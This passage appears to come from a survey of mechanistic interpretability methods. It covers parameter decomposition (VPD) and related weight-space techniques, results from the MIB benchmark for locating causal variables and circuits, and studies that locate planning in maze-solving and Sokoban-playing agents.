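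The same requirement prevents a decomposition from working as a lookup table. Without it, a method could create one component for each training example, choose that component's weights to give the right output on the example, and treat the other components as unimportant there. The decomposition would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network computes them.

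### Searching for the worst case

Testing at random strengths can still miss serious errors. Suppose that, of 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents, 50 raise a token's logit by 0.1 each and the other 50 lower it by the same amount. At full strength, they cancel out. At random strengths, they typically shift the logit by about 0.3. But removing only the 50 that lower the logit raises it by 5, which multiplies the odds of that token by almost 150.

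Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in April 2026, searches for such combinations by gradient ascent. Its training penalizes the damage from both the worst removal strengths it finds and random ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the worst-case search, they could find combinations of supposedly harmless removals that made the model's predictions worse than random.

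An unlimited search would be too strict, though. A network that stores many circuits in superposition will have a little interference from unused circuits. On any one input, an optimizer could remove all the interference that pushes one way and make almost any decomposition fail. To prevent this, the evaluation has to use the same strengths for every text in a batch. This still penalizes errors that recur across texts, but makes it harder to exploit the interference in a single text.

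VPD minimizes a sum of five terms:

loss = 0.5 · (worst-case error) + 0.5 · (random error) + λ₁ Σ gᵖ + λ₂ (frequency penalty) + λ₃ (leftover)²

Both errors are KL divergences, which measure how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and are zero when the sets are identical. The leftover is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and the last term keeps it small.

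The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, the penalty on an importance of 0.5 is a quarter of the penalty on an importance of 1, but at p = 0.4 it is 76%. This change pushes intermediate values toward 0 or 1.

A rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated jobs, which is why the method includes a frequency penalty. Suppose a subcomponent is important on 200 tokens, 100 for each job. Splitting it in two would leave the sum of importances at 200. The frequency penalty multiplies each subcomponent's total importance n by log₂(1 + n). This gives about 1,530 for the combined version and 1,332 in total for the two separate ones, so the penalty favors the split. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think this is necessarily the best way to encourage simple parts, and they say the field still lacks a general measure of how simple a computation is.

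Local loss landscape decomposition, which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed in 2025, looks for parts of a network without removing anything. For each input, it calculates a gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights would affect the difference between the network's output and a reference output. It then searches for a set of directions in the space of all weights such that a few of them can reproduce the gradient for any one input.

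In the example matrix, the gradient of the first output with respect to the weights is [[x₁, x₂], [0, 0]]. On the input (1, 1), multiplying this gradient entry by entry with the second piece and summing gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so adjusting that piece's strength has no effect on the first output. For the first piece, the result is 3. The method recovered known subnetworks almost perfectly in toy models and has also been applied to a transformer and an image network. But like attribution patching, it relies on gradients, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing a piece entirely.

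### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices. It used 9,972 of them, and on average only 205 had an importance above zero at each token.

The network that predicts the importances is itself a transformer with eight layers. Its dimensions imply around 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The rule for deciding when each subcomponent matters is therefore complex, even though the subcomponents themselves may be simple.

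The researchers tested how much of the model the subcomponents capture by measuring how well it predicts new text with different subcomponents in place. They also calculated how much of its original training the model had needed to predict text equally well.

| Subcomponents in the weights | Prediction loss | Share of training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
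| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, each at a random strength of at least g | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is more serious than it looks. The roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD identifies as important therefore leave out much of what the model learned later. Other methods have this problem too. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder left a model equivalent to one with 10% of the original training, though such comparisons between models are rough.

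In the worst-case tests, which searched for harmful removals among the unimportant subcomponents, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore severely damages the model's performance, although these combinations are hard to find. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition needs to survive only the removals that someone might realistically make, but they acknowledge not knowing how much robustness that requires.

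### How the pieces compare with transcoder features

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks with reconstructions, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss in accuracy. But they had trained the transcoders as usual to match each layer's activations, whereas they had trained VPD to match the model's final output. When they retrained the transcoders to match the final output too, VPD lost this advantage. In one such comparison, the prediction loss rose by about 0.23 with a transcoder and about 0.42 with VPD.

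The retrained transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The first kind raised the loss by as little as 0.18 on the original activations, but by roughly 2.9 to 3.5 on activations containing earlier errors. VPD raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both cases. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors, while VPD's reconstruction consists of pieces of the real weights.

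Transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones when their dictionary gets larger. In a per-layer transcoder with a dictionary of about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a version with 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between versions with half and four times the standard capacity. Over that range, the number of subcomponents VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

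To compare how interpretable the parts are, the researchers used an intruder test. They gave a language model several texts that activate the same part, plus one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, but only if importances below 0.1 didn't count as activations.

Repeated runs of VPD don't find the same parts, which is the most awkward result for the method. The researchers ran it with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent's read and write directions to the most similar ones in another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.13 before training. For the matrices as a whole, it was 0.28. Per-layer transcoders with their usual training reached 0.81.

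Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful ways to split a network, just as there are many sets of weights that solve a task. If so, it is risky to call any single subcomponent *the* part that carries a variable. A researcher who finds a candidate should at least check that something similar appears in another run.

### Attention that several heads share

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, which can be misleading if several heads perform a function together. VPD instead splits each attention matrix as a whole, so a single subcomponent can have weights in every head.

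An attention head decides how much the token at position i should attend to an earlier token at position j by computing a score. The head's query matrix converts the vector xᵢ into a query, its key matrix converts xⱼ into a key, and the score depends on the product of the two. If both matrices are sums of rank-one subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs. Leaving out the model's adjustment for the distance between the tokens, it is

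score(i, j) = Σ (xᵢ · V_q)(U_q · U_k)(V_k · xⱼ)

where q runs over the query subcomponents and k over the key subcomponents. In each term, the outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the pair, and the middle factor measures how well the pair fits together in that head.

In the second layer, VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that are important on almost every token. Together they increase attention to tokens a short distance back. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them heavily. Removing other query subcomponents had hardly any effect. A researcher studying one head at a time might have missed that several heads share this behavior, because one of the layer's six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and could have been labeled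 the previous-token head.

Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually important only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem". One key subcomponent responds to "it", and another mainly to "there". Without a matching key, the query has nothing to attend to, so its activity doesn't affect the output. These subcomponents sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

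### A princess, a prince and a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the subcomponents behind particular predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances that had to preserve only this prediction, which let them discard those the model uses only for the rest of the text.

They did this in two ways. The first required only that the model still predict "her" with all the other subcomponents removed. Six subcomponents were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Four of them carry information from "princess" to "lost", apparently including that the person is female. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With the same six, the model also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

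These six subcomponents are only part of the circuit, since a worst-case search over the others brought the probability of "her" below 0.0005. When the researchers required the prediction to hold up under such a search, they had to keep 150 subcomponents, and even then the search reduced the probability to 0.443. The other 144 or so seem to matter partly because they suppress competing predictions. The small circuit gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did, which was a warning sign because a faithful account should also reproduce the model's uncertainty.

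For "The prince lost", the researchers again found six subcomponents that were enough on their own and a larger, more robust set, this time of 160. Of the 150 subcomponents in the robust set for the princess, 95 also appeared in the prince's set at the same positions. In the small circuits, the subcomponents that carried information from "prince" were less specific to gender than those that carried it from "princess", and running the princess prompt with only the prince's six subcomponents produced "his". This suggests that the model outputs "his" by default and changes to "her" only when there is evidence for it.

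In the second case study, the model was given "< u , v" and predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents together reduced this to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions toward other closing symbols. The model apparently still represented that something was open, but not which kind of bracket. A researcher could easily have treated these two pieces of information as a single variable.

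The robust set for this prediction contained 158 subcomponents. Attention carries information about the opening bracket to the last token, and the second and third layers both matter. The second layer first signals that the current position is inside some kind of brackets or code. The third layer partly builds on this signal, and one of its query subcomponents then searches for the opening symbol.

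This case also shows that simply removing a component can be misleading. Removing the second layer's attention output from the full model reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. But removing it from a version that kept only the important subcomponents left the probability close to 1, which made the attention output look irrelevant.

### Changing what a piece writes

A rank-one subcomponent is easy to edit because its read and write directions are separate. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that responds to the eyes of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that favors the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit required no training and changed the model's other predictions little.

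For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix using LoRA, a standard method that learns a small change to a model's weights. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to them. So the edit shows that this subcomponent does roughly what they thought, but not that most behaviours are as easy to change.

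### From a catalogue to one variable

VPD produces about 10,000 subcomponents without using a specified decision variable, so a researcher still has to find the ones relevant to a particular variable. One possible method, based on the pronoun study, is to pick prompts that differ in the variable, such as "princess" and "prince", find the subcomponents necessary for each prediction, and compare the two sets. Subcomponents that appear in only one set, or that behave differently in each, are candidates.

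The next step would be an interchange intervention on a candidate. If x is the matrix's input and y its output, the experimenter would change the output on the base input to

y ← y + U(V · x_source − V · x_base)

and check whether the model gives the answer that a causal model predicts. This resembles the swap in DAS with a single direction, except that U and V can differ. That could help when variables overlap. In the earlier example where S lay along (1, 0) and c along (1, 1)/√2, no single direction could both read S cleanly and leave c alone. A subcomponent that reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 0) can do both.

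The pronoun and bracket studies don't go this far. They rely on removing subcomponents and using gradients to trace the connections between them. This is good evidence that certain subcomponents affect the choice between "her" and "his", but it doesn't show that they encode gender rather than, say, a short list of words that "her" often follows. One of the subcomponents on the path from "princess" also responds to scientific text, so it doesn't encode gender alone.

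*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) avoids building the full catalogue by decomposing only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs. It leaves everything else in one large leftover component per matrix. Training alternates between the chosen inputs and ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's output even when an adversary removes the leftover. On ordinary text, the leftover stays in place, but training still penalizes the subcomponents whenever they are important, which discourages interference with unrelated text.

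They tried this on the same four-layer model, using CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the computation the full decomposition used. A model with only these subcomponents behaved similarly to the original on CSS but failed on everything else, mostly predicting "the" when given English.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also looked at two very common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", in a larger, 12-layer transformer. The method found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one line and some shared. They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed.

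This is stronger evidence than a removal because they predicted a specific wrong answer in advance, like the B in the box question. They also report that they tried swapping only these pairs, so they didn't pick the best result from many attempts. But the task is very easy, since the model only has to recall two memorized abbreviations.

A researcher looking for an answer position could use multiple-choice questions as the chosen inputs. This would also find the subcomponents that read the question, recognize the format and print the letter, so the researcher would still have to compare questions with different answer positions. The labels would also have to vary, as in an interchange intervention, because otherwise a single subcomponent could handle both position and letter.

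### What stands in the way of larger models

Vigouroux and Sharkey's largest model has 85 million weights outside its embeddings, while the models in which researchers have looked for answer positions have billions. They estimate that fully decomposing a leading language model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. They also warn that if a model has two mechanisms for the same task, a decomposition may keep only one, because one is enough to reproduce the output.

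The amount of computation required may not be the only obstacle. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to a single matrix in each of three pretrained models. On Gemma-2-2B, its subcomponents scored 0.20 on an intruder test, no better than guessing. The researchers' method, which ties each weight component to a feature in the activations, scored 0.62. They attribute much of the difference to the training signal. VPD is trained using the model's final output, which is many layers away from the matrix in a deep model, while their method is trained to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. Adding the same local signal to VPD improved its results, but they were still worse than those of the other method.

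This is a reason to doubt that VPD scales well, but it isn't decisive. Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method, and VPD has several settings that need careful tuning for each model. Their method also omits VPD's worst-case training and doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights, so its parts may be easier to describe but may not be safe to remove in every combination.

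Bushnaq and colleagues list further problems with their explanations, which are graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt. The graphs don't show the function that connects the subcomponents, so nobody could run a graph in place of the model. The gradients used to build the graphs can also underestimate an influence, for example when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token.

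A mechanism can also span several matrices, while each subcomponent belongs to only one. An optional step in VPD therefore groups subcomponents that tend to be important on the same token. In the bracket study, it grouped subcomponents from two attention layers that all respond to opening angle brackets. But it can't group subcomponents that work together at different tokens, such as a query on a verb and a key on the word "it" before the verb. If the model assembles a decision from several places in a prompt, the subcomponents involved would not all be grouped together.

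## How accurately do the methods find known variables?

Researchers who introduce a new method usually choose the tasks and models they test it on, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the benchmark that includes the box question, to test many methods on the same tasks and models. MIB's variables are known in the sense that a person can write an algorithm that uses them. Nobody knows in advance whether a language model uses them too, so a method may score low because it failed to find the variables or because the model doesn't use them.

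### Two tracks and a private test set

MIB includes simple multiple-choice questions about colors, school science questions from the ARC dataset, and sums with numbers of up to two digits. In its names task, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In another task, RAVEL, the model has to give the continent, country or language of a city.

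The main models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task. For example, GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the color questions correctly, so searching it for the answer position would be of little use.

In the circuit track, researchers look for the parts and connections a model needs for a whole task. In the variable track, they look for the part that plays the role of one variable in a causal model. RAVEL is only in the variable track.

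Each task has public questions for training and testing, plus a private test set that entrants never see. Entrants upload their circuit, or the code for their swap, and the organizers' software runs the test. In the names task, the private questions use names and objects that don't appear in the public questions. This makes it harder to tailor a method to the test, even by accident. Some sets are small, though, such as the color task's 110 training questions and 50 private test questions.

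### Scoring a search for the carry

An entry for the carry specifies a layer and a token, such as the second number in "17 + 25". It also includes a reversible way to convert the activations there into features, and lists the ones that are supposed to hold the carry. The features could be directions found by DAS or the original neurons.

To score the entry, the software copies those features from 30 + 47 into the model's run on 17 + 25. As in the earlier example, the entry passes on this pair only if the model now answers 32. The overall score is the IIA.

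Half of the sources are random sums. The others flip the carry but change little else, such as 11 + 71 for a base of 17 + 75, where the answer should fall from 92 to 82. A swap with no effect would fail on all of these pairs but pass on about half of the random ones, because two random sums have the same carry about half the time. A method that found nothing would therefore score about 25%. Muratore and Mathis (2026) checked this in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* by swapping random directions, which scored 26%.

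The other variables have their own minimum scores, which a swap with no effect would get. For the answer position, the minimum is 33%, because one of the three kinds of source changes only the letters and a swap with no effect passes on those pairs. On RAVEL, it is about 50%, because half of the base prompts ask about a different attribute from the one being swapped.

### The scores

The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over all layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The answer position is from the color task, and the last three columns are from RAVEL. The bottom row is the expected score for a swap with no effect.

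| Method | Answer position | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
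| No effect | 33 | 25 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |

The methods succeed most clearly at finding the answer position. DAS reached 91% by swapping only 16 directions out of 4,096, so those directions probably hold something close to the position. The 64% for a city's country is a weaker result, since leaving the network unchanged would score about 50%.

The best layer's score is more useful than the average across layers for locating a variable, because a low average may only mean that the model hasn't computed the variable in its early layers. But a high best-layer score can be too easy to achieve. For the answer letter, copying the full vector scored 100%, which is bound to happen just before the output.

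DAS had the highest scores in this table. Mueller and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since DAS is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the causal model's predictions.

The names task uses a different score. Mueller and colleagues searched four attention heads in GPT-2 small for two variables, the position and the identity of the person doing the giving. Their causal model predicts how strongly GPT-2 should prefer one name to the other after a swap, and the score is the average squared error of these predictions. DAS had errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best choice of whole heads. An error of 2.2 means the predictions were typically off by about 1.5 logits, which is a fairly rough match because they only range from −2.7 to 2.8.

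### What the low carry scores could mean

No method found the carry reliably. In Gemma-2 2B, the best layer scored 35% with DAS and 44% with the most successful masks. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results no better than chance. They suspect Llama did better because its tokenizer keeps a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma's splits it into digits.

One possible explanation is that the models encode the carry in a way these methods can't detect. DAS and the masks all assume that a variable is encoded linearly, and the carry might not be. Another possible explanation is that the causal model is wrong, and the language models add numbers without computing a separate carry.

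A low score alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but the results for the two kinds of source give some evidence. In Llama, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers when the source differed from the base only in the carry, but it failed completely with random sources. Mueller and colleagues think DAS had found the tens digit of the answer instead.

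If the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71, the causal model predicts 82, which is also the source's answer. Copying the tens digit of the source's answer would therefore pass the test. But if the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the same swap would copy a 7 and produce 72 instead of the predicted 32.

Later methods haven't done much better than DAS on Llama. Two of them reached 64% and 65% in their best layers. Bad tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for DAS's score, but the newer methods are closely related to DAS and may share its limitations. Testing a different causal model of addition might be more productive. Muratore and Mathis warn that versions of the MIB paper report different arithmetic scores. The table above uses the version they could reproduce from the released code.

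### SAE features did no better than neurons

In the table, a mask over SAE features scores lower than a mask over neurons in every column, even though researchers train SAEs because they expect the learned features to be better units than neurons. The results for Gemma are more mixed. In the best layer, SAE features score slightly higher than neurons for continent and language, but much lower for the answer position, at 65% against 84%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose.

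The SAEs were at a disadvantage because an SAE reproduces an activation vector only approximately. The experimenters kept the part it missed at its value on the base input, so if that part encoded some of the answer position, the swap couldn't change it. A mask over neurons can swap the whole vector. But anyone who used these SAEs to isolate a variable would have the same problem.

The result also covers only publicly available SAEs and variables that people had already named. An SAE might still suggest a variable nobody had thought of, but MIB doesn't test this.

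### Circuits made of connections or of whole nodes

To score a circuit, the software gives every part outside it the value from a source input with a different answer. Let m be the logit of the base's right answer minus the logit of the source's. The circuit's faithfulness is then

f = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every part takes its source value. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8 = 0.75.

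Each method must supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between f and 1 across all sizes up to the full model, so lower is better. A method whose circuits all recovered nothing would score about 0.75, because the gap would stay at 1 up to half the model and then shrink to 0 between there and the full model.

Very small circuits barely affect this average distance. If every circuit with at most 1% of the connections failed completely and every larger one was perfect, the average would still be only about 0.01. A near-zero average therefore doesn't show that a method can find a very small faithful circuit.

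For most tasks, the correct circuit is unknown. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to do the names task using a circuit they had specified. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. In that column, higher is better and guessing scores about 0.5.

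| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colors, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients from the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
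| Integrated gradients for nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Circuits made of chosen connections matched the full model much better than circuits made of nodes. Mueller and colleagues think this is because adding a node to a circuit also adds all its outgoing connections, including those not needed for the task. In these tests, the nodes were individual neurons in the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks, and each counted as a fraction of the connections leaving its component.

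MIB has a second circuit score, which rises the more strongly a circuit favors the right answer. Nodes sometimes scored higher on it than connections, for example 1.87 to 1.05 on Llama's color questions. But a score above 1 means the circuit tends to favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so it isn't evidence of a faithful explanation.

Exact patching measures effects that the gradient methods only estimate, yet it was the best method only for GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. Neither reason obviously explains why exact patching did worse than guessing on the known circuit.

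Results on the known circuit also give reason to doubt the other circuit scores. Information flow routes, a method that compares vectors without intervening on the model, scored 0.71 on the known circuit, level with integrated gradients from the inputs. But on the names task in Qwen, Gemma and Llama, its circuits were about as unfaithful as random ones, or worse. Either the small trained model is unlike ordinary language models, or finding the right connections and reproducing the output are fairly different tasks.

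### Newer entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. One entry did well by averaging the scores of several existing methods. Another dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data. On the circuit-model distance, these entries mostly matched the best earlier methods without clearly beating them.

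Only one team entered the variable track. Its two methods add a nonlinear step to DAS during training, either a small MLP or a simpler function that squashes large values. Both beat DAS on RAVEL. In Llama's best layer, the MLP version scored 89% for continent, 78% for country and 79% for language, compared with 83%, 64% and 70% for DAS. The simpler version was within a point of the MLP version's scores, but on the carry it only equaled DAS.

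Arad and colleagues caution that nonlinear maps can be flexible enough to learn a variable that the model doesn't contain. They call for further checks before treating the gains as discoveries about Llama. The simpler version's success suggests that the MLP's extra flexibility didn't cause the gains, but it doesn't show whether Llama contains the variables.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) allows different directions to matter in different parts of activation space. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers, groups activations into regions, each with its own center and ten directions along which activations typically vary. It then describes each activation by its region and its offset from that region's center along those directions.

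The method learns the regions without using information about any variable, and a mask then selects the relevant pieces. On Llama, it scored 81.6% for continent, 62.8% for country and 67.3% for language, close to DAS and well above SAE features. For the answer position, it scored 70.5%, ahead of SAE features at 65.6% but far behind DAS at 91.7%. Shafran and colleagues tested their own method on the validation questions and copied most of the other scores from the MIB paper, so small differences mean little.

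They also repeated the test on Gemma using only the centers of the regions. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, but the score for the answer position fell from 80% to 39%, not far above the 33% for doing nothing. The region an activation is in seems to encode facts about a city, while its location within the region seems to encode the answer position.

The method of Muratore and Mathis uses the same kind of swap as DAS but doesn't need a causal model that computes the right answer. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the four labels in order and specifies that the base should take on the source's choice. The training target is the network's own probabilities, so if the network gives 82% to the second option in the source, the swap should make it give 82% to the second option in the base.

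In Llama, this method scored 80% on average for the answer position and 91% in the best layer, compared with 77% and 91% for DAS. It scored lower than DAS on RAVEL. Muratore and Mathis found that the two methods performed about equally on the color task when given the same data and number of training steps. A lead of a few points in MIB may therefore come from longer training rather than a better method.

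### What a high score leaves open

An entry passes or fails on each pair, so the score doesn't measure how far a swap moved the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that swaps along directions learned by DAS often affect the output more than copying the entire vector does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such swap just before the output changed the log odds of a movie review's last word three times as much as copying the entire vector did. Changing only the training objective removed most of the excess in their experiments. If copying the entire vector already produces the predicted answer, IIA counts both swaps as correct despite the exaggerated effect.

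Another limitation of MIB is that it uses only questions that the model gets right, while researchers often most want to know what a model decided when it was wrong. Muratore and Mathis looked at 111 pairs of science questions where Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly. Swapping directions trained on Gemma's own probabilities transferred its wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the right answers. But the directions trained on the right answers scored slightly higher on MIB, at 71.5% compared with 70.0%. MIB can therefore give a higher score to directions that are worse at tracking what the model chose.

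MIB's largest model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and its tasks have short answers. Researchers also chose each variable in advance and, in most tasks, a few tokens at which to look for it. A method that does well at finding an answer position may not help find a variable that nobody has proposed, or one that a model assembles over a long chain of reasoning.

Even the directions found for the answer position may generalize less well than their score suggests. Muratore and Mathis trained directions on color questions with lettered options and tested them on questions with numbered options. When the source had numbered options and the base had lettered ones, swapping these directions moved the answer to the correct position at least 92% of the time. When the base had the numbered options, the swap worked less than half the time, although Gemma answers 95% of numbered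 questions correctly. Gemma must therefore rely partly on something other than these directions when it answers numbered questions.

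## Where have decisions been located in trained models?

MIB uses small tasks designed to be easy to check. Other researchers have searched a particular network for a decision it makes in ordinary use. Some of the clearest results come from agents that play games, because their plans concern squares on a board. A researcher can compare the activation at a square with what the agent later does there.

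### A target in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It studies a network with 3.5 million parameters, trained to guide an agent through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

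The network is convolutional, so each layer arranges its activations into channels, and each channel is a grid that covers the whole maze. One layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 that tracked the location of the cheese.

To test the channels, the researchers copied in their values from other mazes. They recorded the agent's most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed this action 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The two conditions resemble sensitive and invariant pairs, but the test is weaker than an IIA score because any change of action counted, not just the predicted one. The changes in the same-place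 condition suggest that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's location.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one activation in one channel to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the agent's probability per step of following the direct route to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 after they edited one channel and 0.695 after they edited all 11. At those rates, the agent would follow a ten-step route without deviating only about 1% and 3% of the time, respectively. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside these channels.

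The 11 channels seem to encode information that the decision depends on, not the decision itself. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference represented how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction. The result makes more sense if subtracting it causes the later layers to compute as if the maze had no cheese.

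### Planned moves in a box-pushing game

Later research looked for whole sequences of moves. Sokoban players push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The agent is a recurrent network whose three layers run three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

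Bush and colleagues proposed two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Linear probes that read only the 32 numbers at a square predicted these variables far better than probes that read the board itself. Adding the numbers from neighboring squares hardly helped, so the network stores this part of the plan at the square it concerns.

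The researchers wrote a value into the plan by adding the probe's vector for that value to the activations at the chosen square. They tested this on two types of level: in one, the agent had a short and a long route, and in the other, a box did. For each type, they made 200 levels by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-designed ones. They wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a direction of movement on one square of the long route, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of a similar size.

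| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random directions | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only one step of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In their examples, the plan the probes decoded after the edit followed the new route.

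In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that the probes weren't necessary. They examined another agent with the same architecture and labeled its 96 channels by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high activation at a square usually means that the agent or a box will later leave that square in a particular direction.

To test the labels, they erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute its value from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

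Editing the channels to make the agent choose a different move worked 86.3% of the time for box-movement channels and 53.2% for agent-movement channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on probes. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which lowers their success rate. Editing channels that hold just the next move worked about 99% of the time, but these channels come almost immediately before the output, where a high success rate is easy to get.

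Reading individual channels also showed how the network handles two boxes that cross the same square at different times and in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first push is over, then moves it to a short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' variables couldn't represent the later push while the first was still pending, because they covered only the next push to occur.

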